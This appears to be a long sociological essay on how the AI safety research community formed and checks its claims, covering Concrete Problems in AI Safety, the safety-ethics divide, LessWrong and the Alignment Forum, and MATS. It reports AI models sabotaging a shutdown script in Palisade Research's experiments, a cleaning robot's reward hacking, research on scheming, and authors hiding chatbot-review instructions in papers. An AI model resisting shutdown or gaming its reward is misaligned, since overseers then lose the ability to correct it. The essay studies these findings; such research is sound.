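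Many researchers did not take worries about long-term AI seriously. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that researchers at the four White House symposia on AI that summer often insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. But when they described their own work, they kept raising control, transparency and bias, which also matter for more advanced systems. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

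Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was a prominent exception. Having co-written the standard textbook on AI, he had the standing that Frickel and Gross expect of people who start a scientific/intellectual movement (SIM), which Yudkowsky lacked. Russell told his colleagues that safety was part of their job. He said that civil engineers have no special term for building bridges that stay up, because that is what building a bridge means. An engineer can accept this comparison without having any view about superintelligence.

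Russell and his students also expressed the worry mathematically. In their model of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016), a machine's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it isn't given those preferences and has to infer them from her behaviour. Under some conditions, such a machine has an incentive to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something she dislikes.

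### Five problems with a cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley restated the AI safety problem without relying on superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) dealt with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. The researchers thought that invoking superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise, as critics such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

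Dario Amodei explained the plan in the interview that Conn introduced. He had found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking. He had also found technical papers on particular ways machine-learning systems fail, but these rarely referred to one another. He wanted to fill the "middle space" between these two kinds of work with general lessons about systems that people were already building or soon would be.

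The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designers may have given the system the wrong goal. They may know the right goal but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it. Or the system may do harm because it is still learning, or because it learned from the wrong examples. An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrates five research problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer, and its designers rewarded it only for cleaning.
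- Reward hacking: the designers reward the robot when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out new ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: a robot that learned its job on factory floors uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

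Other researchers could find faults in the proposed solutions and try to improve on them. To protect the vase, for example, a designer might subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for changing its surroundings. The simplest penalty is *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀), the distance between the present state of the room, *s*ₜ, and its state at the start, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this robot would also try to stop people from changing anything, since their changes would reduce its reward too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

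"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested experiments for each problem, such as building a speech recogniser that detects when an unfamiliar accent has made its transcripts unreliable. Like the Ames test for mutagens, this experiment was useful to people who doubted the larger fear. A company that sells speech recognition wants to know when its product fails, whether or not its engineers worry about human extinction. In Whitley's terms, the paper reduced task uncertainty by giving researchers model problems and some agreement about what would count as progress on them.

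### What the framing kept and left out

Readers who worried about superintelligence could still find their concern in the paper. Amodei said in the interview that reward hacking or side effects in a system more powerful than people would lead to the kind of scenario that Bostrom described. He expected experiments on current systems to help researchers understand those scenarios, and described his disagreement with people who studied them directly as tactical.

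By Amodei's account, the paper pleased everyone. Newspapers praised Google for being practical, and people concerned with long-term risk were mostly positive. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly criticised such concern, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei had a stake in the paper and was speaking only two months after it appeared, but it did become standard material. *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, computer science course notes from Simon Fraser University in Canada, begins with the paperclip machine, says that many people find such ideas far-fetched, and moves on to the cleaning robot.

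This framing left out failures that do not begin with a technical mistake. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real cases. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk, but the car's human operator was also looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely used the means they had to check on operators. The American investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

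Raji and Dobbe also objected to the assumption that designers mean well. Amodei's definition of an accident excludes cases where a company knows that its product harms other people and sells it anyway. It also excludes harm done before the product exists, for example to poorly paid workers who label disturbing images to train a system.

Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and policy as related work, and said that they strongly supported it. But they treated fairness as separate from safety, and one of Amodei's own examples shows how awkward this was. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, and he explained the error as distributional shift, because the software had learned mostly from pictures of white people. Researchers in AI ethics, who study present social harms such as bias and lack of accountability, see the same error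 as a case of racial bias.

### Counting the papers

AI ethics has had its own conferences since 2018, mainly the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to find out how separate ethics and safety research had become. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and the other three are AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

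Roytburg and Miller first searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". The search returned 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. In a trial on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, its false-positive rate was 41.3 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. They therefore used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper by whether safety or ethics was its main topic, based on the title and abstract. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

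Of these papers, 44.6 per cent contained only safety terms, 45.9 per cent only ethics terms, and 9.5 per cent both. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Most of the papers came from the nine general conferences, where safety and ethics papers together made up about 5 per cent of all papers.

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written one together. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links joined people in the same camp. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. According to their abstract, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of these bridging connections, but their results table gives 88.1 per cent for the best-connected 5 per cent of authors rather than papers. They conclude that contact between the two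 camps depends on a few people, and that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

### How much of the divide comes from the method

The bridging figure provides little information about safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the camp labels among the authors without changing the network, the top 5 per cent of authors still carried 86.4 per cent of the bridging paths. Nearly all the concentration therefore comes from the ordinary structure of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect most of the others.

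Their evidence on distance is also mixed. In 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, the two were linked by five or fewer co-authorship steps, against 21.5 per cent with random labels, which suggests a real gap. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were linked this closely, so ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

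The figure of 83.1 per cent is more robust, because random pairing between two camps of similar size would put only about half of the links inside a camp. However, 51.0 per cent of the authors in the network are "mixed", meaning that their papers contain terms from both lists. Another 27.0 per cent are purely safety authors and 22.0 per cent purely ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller also give separate in-group figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, which together produce exactly 83.1 per cent if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. They therefore seem to have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, "deeply insular" is a strong description of a network in which half of the regular authors use both vocabularies.

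The labels are crude. The language model was used to select papers, but a keyword count was used to assign each paper to a camp. Two people checked 120 of the model's selection decisions and agreed with it closely, but their check did not test the camp labels. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about AI transparency counts as mixed whatever its approach. The safety list also includes "validation" and "out-of-distribution", which are common terms in machine learning, so some of the "pure safety" authors may never have thought of themselves as part of the AI safety community.

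Other gaps in the data could hide a wider divide. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review, and lacked the 2025 proceedings of two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Safety researchers publish a lot in preprints and on forums, so the study probably misses many of the people closest to Bostrom's original worry. It still supports the modest conclusion that researchers tend to write with others who use the same vocabulary, though a large group uses both vocabularies.

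### The dispute over what counts as AI safety

Roytburg and Miller link the divide to two complaints. Some ethics researchers object that concern about unlikely future catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is harming now, and critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres also attack the ideology behind that concern. Some engineers find calls for justice or inclusion too vague to build into a system.

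In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition that would include both groups. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree if asked. But they argue that, in practice, safety researchers often reserve the term for catastrophes caused by future systems, or treat their subject as a branch of safety engineering, which makes work on bias, misinformation and privacy seem marginal.

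Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition matters in practice, because the borders of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments consult as experts. A wide definition would show how much the two kinds of research have in common and encourage people to compare projects by how much harm they might prevent, regardless of their label.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues used "AI safety" to mean the prevention of accidents, and treated fairness, privacy and deliberate misuse as separate topics. The paper has been cited as an example of the wide definition, but it is a doubtful one. It set the early research agenda and already used the term more narrowly, although its narrower usage had nothing to do with catastrophe.

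Another problem with the wide definition is that it groups research by aim, and people who share an aim may be unable to judge each other's work. A study of the people who label training data and a proof about reward functions could both reduce harm, but few researchers are competent to review both. Medicine has a broad aim too, but medical researchers largely agree on how to test a treatment. Whitley expects members of a field to share skills, and admitting more kinds of research would leave them with fewer in common unless newcomers and existing members learned to assess one another's work. The narrower usage has the same problem, since preventing catastrophe is also an aim rather than a method.

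Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, look instead for problems that both groups already study. They describe four ways the groups can deal with each other: trying to discredit each other, avoiding the disagreement, sharing a venue without addressing each other's arguments, and "critical bridging", in which the groups state their disagreements openly and cooperate where they can. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging.

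A comparison of 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, based mainly on their titles and abstracts, found that ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already occurred, and safety researchers more about risks that growing capabilities might bring. Both wrote about transparency, the difficulty of reproducing results and the weakness of existing governance. People can cooperate on a shared problem without first agreeing on values, but the two groups can also use the same word for different problems. For many ethics researchers, transparency means explaining a decision to the person it affects, while safety researchers more often want to know what is happening inside the model.

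Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from the proceedings of AIES and FAccT. They knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so for safety research they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations include companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, charities such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and university groups such as Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had to identify much of the safety research by who had produced it rather than where it had appeared.

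### A shared conference and a place in universities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Russell helped to found, is an attempt to give the safety and ethics groups a common venue. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a long-established scientific society, published the proceedings of the second, in 2026, which included Roytburg and Miller's study. They praised IASEAI for bringing the groups together but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

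Researchers who attend the same conference may still disagree about standards of evidence. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, most of them recruited through the 2026 IASEAI conference, and interviewed 17. They asked about research with human subjects, such as interviews and experiments. Researchers of all kinds thought it produced useful evidence, but they disagreed about which methods were valid. Technical researchers tended to value it less, and they worked with other disciplines less often. One interviewee complained of people's "obsession with a single metric". The respondents were volunteers, and most attended a conference meant to bring disciplines together, so the divisions may be deeper elsewhere.

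Just over 70 per cent of the people in this survey worked in academia, and about two-thirds held or were completing a doctorate. Universities have also begun to train safety researchers. For example, a publicly funded centre at the University of York has taken doctoral students in the safety of autonomous AI systems since 2024. AI ethics has its own journal, *AI and Ethics*. But university positions can be insecure. In 2024, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded and directed. Frickel and Gross would count the loss of those posts as a setback.

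### The five questions

Safety research at conferences resembles physics in its goal and audience. Researchers want to know how machine-learning systems fail, and they write for other machine-learning researchers. In 2016 Amodei hoped that interesting results would attract more people to the subject, and that some would leave if it became too crowded. People join by learning to do the research and publishing it, usually during or after a doctorate.

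*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors. Google employed three of them, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, supported a fourth, Paul Christiano. The paper also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI. The community's existing network therefore helped to produce a paper that outsiders could accept as ordinary machine learning. Companies and charities have continued to provide many of the community's jobs.

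Many of the conference reviewers who judge whether a claim is good have no connection with the AI safety community. They can reject a badly designed experiment on reward hacking, even if its purpose is worthy. Researchers also criticise one another's safety work in print. At NeurIPS in 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that many AI safety tests largely measure a model's general capability. A company could therefore seem to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

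At these conferences, AI safety is a speciality within machine learning, and its members can lose arguments to people who do not share their cause. The wider discipline sets the standards, so they have less control over reputations than they would in a field of their own. Reviewers also approve only the claims in a paper, so accepting one on side effects does not endorse the view that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Amodei and colleagues made it possible to do this research without taking a position on that view.

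## The Alignment Forum: how the community checks claims outside journals

Conference reviewers rarely have to judge whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, or which research would prevent it. Members of the AI safety community argue about these questions on two websites, LessWrong and its offshoot the Alignment Forum. (Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values.) *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, leaves out both sites but calls them central platforms for some communities. If members can lose reputation by losing an argument about these questions, it should happen on these sites.

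### How a post gains standing

Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. Anyone can read it, and anyone with an account can submit a post, although moderators screen newcomers. A researcher with a new result can write it up in whatever form she likes and publish it the same day. Readers often comment within hours, and she can answer them or correct the post.

Readers also vote on posts, and the votes give each post a score, called karma, which affects how long it stays prominent on the front page. Authors accumulate karma from what they write, and a vote from someone with a lot of karma counts for more than a newcomer's. On comments, readers can vote separately on whether they agree, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Once a year, users review older posts and vote on which have held up best.

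Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only members can post there directly. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a candidate must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the site suggests doing so by posting a lot of good alignment work to LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, so a professor with many conference papers on the subject might not qualify.

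Karma resembles the reputations that Whitley described, because colleagues' past judgements of a researcher affect how much her own judgement counts. But it is a crude measure of expertise, because karma earned from LessWrong posts on other subjects, such as transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human biological limits) or LessWrong itself, also adds weight to a vote on an alignment post. The Alignment Forum reduces this problem by keeping a separate score.

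### How this differs from conference review

| Stage | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | A large machine-learning conference |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Moderators screen newcomers, and members decide whom to admit to the Alignment Forum | Several reviewers read the paper, and a more senior researcher weighs their reports |
| Who judges | Whoever chooses to read, comment and vote | Reviewers assigned by the organisers, who normally do not see the authors' names |
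| What the author receives | Public comments and a score, starting within hours | Private or public reviews, a chance to reply, and a decision after about three months at best |
| After publication | Readers can keep objecting, and the author can edit the post | The paper stays in the proceedings, usually with no official place for a refutation |

Nobody has to read a forum post, whereas assigned reviewers have to read papers even when the papers bore them and they have never heard of the writers. If a post attracts no objections, it may be correct, or the people who could have found a mistake may not have read it.

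People who prefer the forums usually do so because they are faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

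Speed is a good reason to post first, but it doesn't explain why researchers would not submit the work to a conference later, since machine-learning researchers of all kinds already put preprints online before review. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to write papers. None of these reasons is that conference reviewers judge safety research badly.

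Such a complaint has good grounds, however. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and enough overworked academics have handed it to ChatGPT that the ICML conference condemned the practice. It also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that ask a chatbot for a favourable review. Even careful reviewers often disagree. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23 per cent of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

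Conferences are also poor at correcting mistakes after publication. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, gives the example of "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", a critique of a well-known machine-learning paper. The critique appeared in Distill, a respected online journal, and has received about 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it criticised. On a forum, readers of the original claim are more likely to see an objection to it. But *Position* also finds fault with informal critiques, because independent experts have not checked them and the websites that host them may disappear.

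Some people close to the community would trust conventional review more. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls peer review at prestigious venues the best institution ever invented for collaborative truth-seeking. The only substitute it accepts is agreement that a claim is correct among everyone with the technical expertise to understand it. Debate on the Alignment Forum does not meet that standard, because many people with the relevant expertise do not take part.

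### Who gets a hearing

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton proposed four norms that help science to produce reliable knowledge:

- Communalism: scientists share their findings openly.
- Universalism: they judge a claim by the evidence and methods, whoever makes it.
- Disinterestedness: they answer to colleagues in ways that make it hard to gain from false claims.
- Organised scepticism: they withhold belief until a claim has survived scrutiny.

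Scientists often break these norms. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and many thought a strong commitment to one's own ideas was useful, even necessary. The norms are therefore more helpful for judging whether colleagues would catch a researcher's bias than whether she is biased.

The Alignment Forum only partly meets the norm of universalism. A newcomer can post there only after existing members decide to trust her. But they are supposed to base that trust on what she has written, so an amateur with no degree can earn it, even though many universities would not consider her.

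Outsiders complain more about what members don't know than about the rule. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how the internal parts of an AI model produce its behaviour, has attracted many new safety researchers. According to Transformer, specialists in natural language processing, an older branch of AI that deals with text and speech, have expressed frustration that these newcomers don't engage with mainstream venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. A conference reviewer from the older speciality might have recognised such a method. The specialists have an interest in getting credit for earlier work, but they may still be right about who did it first.

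Experts who dislike the forums can also make this problem worse by staying away, because unsupported claims are then likely to go unchallenged for longer. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that such claims there lead some established researchers to see its users as overconfident beginners.

Prominent insiders share some of these worries. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR.AI, including Daniel Filan, who made the comparison with oil companies. Eight thought the community was too insular. Of these, two wanted better relations with AI ethics, two wanted more contact with academia, and two said that computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. The two who wanted more contact with academia agreed that posting on the forums speeds up research, but they thought the work gets less review and its average quality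 is lower as a result.

McLean conducted the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, so they may not describe the community as it is now. He chose people partly for their seniority and range of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available. The eight interviewees raised insularity as an important problem, but the other nine did not necessarily disagree. Everyone he approached accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so the criticism did not come from hostile outsiders.

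### What researchers are free to post

The forums do well on communalism. Posts are free to read, and the criticism appears next to the claim. But many safety researchers work for AI companies, which may limit what they can share.

From about 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned more of their research into products, they tightened control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. The review also affected which projects people took on, he said, since few wanted to spend months on something they might not be able to publish. A former researcher at the company said it set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for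 claims about its downsides.

This is anonymous testimony about one company. If it is accurate, the published evidence has a bias that no forum or conference could correct, because nobody there can review results that are never released. Readers who see only favourable findings also can't tell whether unfavourable ones exist.

Some safety researchers have chosen to keep their results secret. MIRI withheld results because it feared they would help developers build more capable AI or encourage more investment in it. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, told McLean that some groups had taken secrecy too far. A group that keeps its results secret gets little feedback from people with other perspectives, so outsiders have reason to doubt the quality of those results. Merton's norm of open sharing depends on discoveries being safe to share, and the community disagrees about when they are.

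### When researchers expect a certain answer

In the 1970s several teams of psychologists taught apes to use signs, and some reported that the animals could form simple sentences. Herbert Terrace believed his own chimpanzee, Nim, could do this until he studied video recordings and saw that Nim was often imitating his teachers. In 2025 the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could repeat the mistakes of the ape research. They thought researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to describe machines in human terms.

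They also blamed the social setting. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they observed that most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that had long argued that very powerful AI might arrive soon. People who fear such systems may be inclined to see rogue behaviour in an ambiguous result, and so may their colleagues. Disinterestedness, in Merton's sense, allows researchers to have hopes and fears but requires them to answer to people who don't share them.

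*What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers, found that more than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single network. This is weaker evidence of groupthink than it sounds, because a long chain of co-authors can link two people who have never met. Academic and company authors also formed separate clusters within the network.

The comparison with ape research has limits too. Terrace was committed to the idea that Nim could learn language, yet he found the error in his own recordings. Summerfield and colleagues criticised the methods of the papers published by then, but did not claim that AI systems could never scheme. They wanted more rigorous research because they took the danger seriously.

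Forum members routinely object to posts, but it is harder to know whether they challenge the community's central assumptions. Four of the people McLean interviewed thought members did not think enough for themselves, and one, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. Nine thought the community had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical research, saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He now favoured experiments, which suggests that at least some researchers changed their methods when better evidence became available.

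### A study of the community's culture

Critics of the community wrote the most direct academic study of these practices, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), published in the online journal *First Monday*. An epistemic culture is the habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The study examines how the community develops and maintains itself, and supports its argument by analyzing four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

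Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. So the people who helped her choose a career also tell her which research to believe. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that nobody can properly evaluate the community's claims without understanding how it combines them with moral convictions.

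University departments also recruit students, give them friends and teach them what to believe. But a physics student can usually join without first caring whether a particular theory is true. Many people enter AI safety because they already think advanced AI may be catastrophic, and someone who stops believing this may lose their reason for being there. The study gives a plausible account of how this could discourage dissent. Measuring how strong the effect is would take other evidence, such as a record of how often members change their minds and what happens to them afterwards.

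Ahmed and colleagues call the group an "epistemic community", which they define by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Peter Haas uses the term more narrowly, for recognised experts who advise governments. A group could meet the first definition without being recognised by anyone else.

Ahmed is also concerned about disclosure. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and some colleagues had seen forum users suggest omitting or downplaying a project's connection with effective altruism. Medical journals ask authors to declare their funding so that readers can take it into account. Readers can't do the same for a connection they don't know about, even if it had no effect on the results.

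The study itself was reviewed in an unusual way. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf said that reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community or too general, and that the editors wanted a supportive process. AI safety researchers could give a similar reason for preferring the Alignment Forum. In both cases, the reviewers were more likely than most people to share the work's assumptions. That does not make the study wrong, but critics with a different outlook should examine it, as they should a post about AI risk.

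### Whether anyone has repeated the result

A community can make up for weak review before publication if independent researchers repeat important experiments afterwards. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers need such checks more than most researchers do. Machine-learning researchers usually want to show what a system can do, and one good demonstration may be enough, but safety researchers often want to show that a system will not do something dangerous. A model that behaves well in 99.9 per cent of tests may still fail disastrously in the rest, or may behave well only because it is being tested.

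Navaie is studying at least 30 alignment papers and has reported a pilot with ten. Four were about training models from human feedback, three about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other safety tests, two about mechanistic interpretability, and one about robustness. He checked each paper for five practices. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, but nine had a substantial discussion of their limitations.

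Finding no cases in so few papers is compatible with a fairly wide range of true rates. When a study finds no cases among *n* papers, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval that Navaie used is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For ten papers this is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8 per cent. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. The interval rules out the practice in a majority of papers, but allows it in about one in four. If he found no cases in 30 papers, the upper end would fall to about 11 per cent.

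The sample is small, and Navaie coded all the papers himself, so nobody yet knows whether a second reader would agree. He did not apply the same test to other machine-learning papers, and he writes that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI as well. The low figure may therefore reflect habits that safety researchers share with the rest of machine learning. The measure also misses a great deal, because authors can seldom cite a replication of a result they are publishing for the first time. They could have asked outsiders to test it beforehand, which is closer to Navaie's proposal that at least one independent team try to break any major safety claim.

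Citation counts also miss checks that researchers later publish on the forums. In July 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported that some AI models working on maths problems had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. The same month Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined the experiment in a post on the Alignment Forum. They suspected that the instructions were ambiguous about whether the models should finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Later that year Palisade reported that, in further tests, some models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to.

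The first reply came far sooner than any conference could have published it, and it identified a specific weakness that Palisade could test. But the two critics worked for a company whose model was among those they examined. Others could repeat their experiment, so readers did not have to rely on their word, but a check by people with no stake in the answer would have been more convincing.

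## MATS: how researchers are recruited, trained and paid

Neel Nanda, one of the two researchers who found a weakness in Palisade's shutdown experiment, also trains newcomers to AI safety. In the winter of 2023–24 he was a mentor at MATS (originally ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS lists Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, as a mentor that winter, along with Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner, two of the experts McLean interviewed about the community's mistakes. The fellowship first ran in the winter of 2021–22, and by the summer of 2026 it counted 631 alumni. So many people now enter AI safety through MATS that looking at its admissions and its donors is a good way to learn who controls careers in the subject.

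### Getting in

Applicants to MATS have often had contact with the AI safety community before they apply. MATS advises people to join a research programme such as SPAR or a technical boot camp such as ARENA, to post their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and to book a free call with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of effective altruism. Many universities also have student groups that run reading courses on AI risk. Few people take all these steps, though. In an informal tally of 218 MATS alumni, only 15 per cent had completed another AI safety fellowship first, although the tally did not count student groups or careers advice.

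The application takes a few hours and asks for short essays, a reasoning test and the names of two referees. The most detailed account of what happens next is an unsigned analysis of the programme's own records from May 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for the summer 2026 cohort:

| Stage | Applicants left | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
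| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored well enough to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Shortlisted by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS selects applicants much as a doctoral programme does. It accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants in the winter of 2023–24. In 2026, its score for experimental research gave 50 per cent of the weight to research skills, 35 per cent to technical ability and 15 per cent to soft skills such as communication.

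A more surprising part of the application form asked applicants to rank the risks from AI. MATS scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors shortlisted 15.1 per cent of the fifth of applicants who agreed most closely with that order, and 3.8 per cent of the fifth who agreed least. The score is a weak predictor of whether any one person was shortlisted. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who was not shortlisted about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

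Applicants who agree with the reference order may simply have read more of the research, which would help them in any case. MATS is also open about wanting "clear mission alignment", and medical schools ask candidates why they want to be doctors. But which AI risks matter most is itself a disputed research question. A physics department that marked applicants on whether they shared its view of string theory would filter out some of the people best placed to correct that view.

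Contacts also help applicants. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors shortlisted 19.6 per cent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, against 7.2 per cent of the rest, though about three-quarters of those shortlisted had no such referee. Professors also give weight to letters from people they know. Social movements rely more heavily on personal ties. The students who volunteered to register Black voters in Mississippi in the summer of 1964 also filled in application forms, which the sociologist Doug McAdam later used to study why some went and others withdrew. He found that those who went had more friends among the other volunteers.

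### Who chooses the mentors

Mentors decide which fellows to take, so the people who pick the mentors also influence who gets in. A MATS report written mainly by Daniel Filan, another of McLean's interviewees, describes how mentors were chosen for the winter of 2024–25. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants out of ten, with four advisers rating the typical applicant. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and some between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.

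MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. It resembles the control by colleagues that Whitley described, since most of the advisers were researchers judging other people's research, though some worked for grant-making organisations. When a reader objected that outsiders could not check the judgement of anonymous advisers, MATS compared the advisers to journal referees. It added that the integrity of the process depends on the editors, "in this case, the MATS team and our primary funders". MATS has since named some of the advisers.

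Donors also affect how many people get in. In its report on the 2023–24 programme, MATS wrote that the number of fellows depends on its funding, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about that season's mentors. University laboratories also take fewer students when their grants run out, but panels of scientists usually advise on those grants, while private donors can consult whomever they like.

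### Twelve weeks, with housing

A fellow who starts in January 2027 will receive $6,400 a month for twelve weeks, with free housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing. Extensions last six to twelve months and pay $7,680 a month, and MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of fellows who apply for one get it. Doctoral students in computer science usually earn less and wait much longer for a proper salary. The students' average stipend is roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer.

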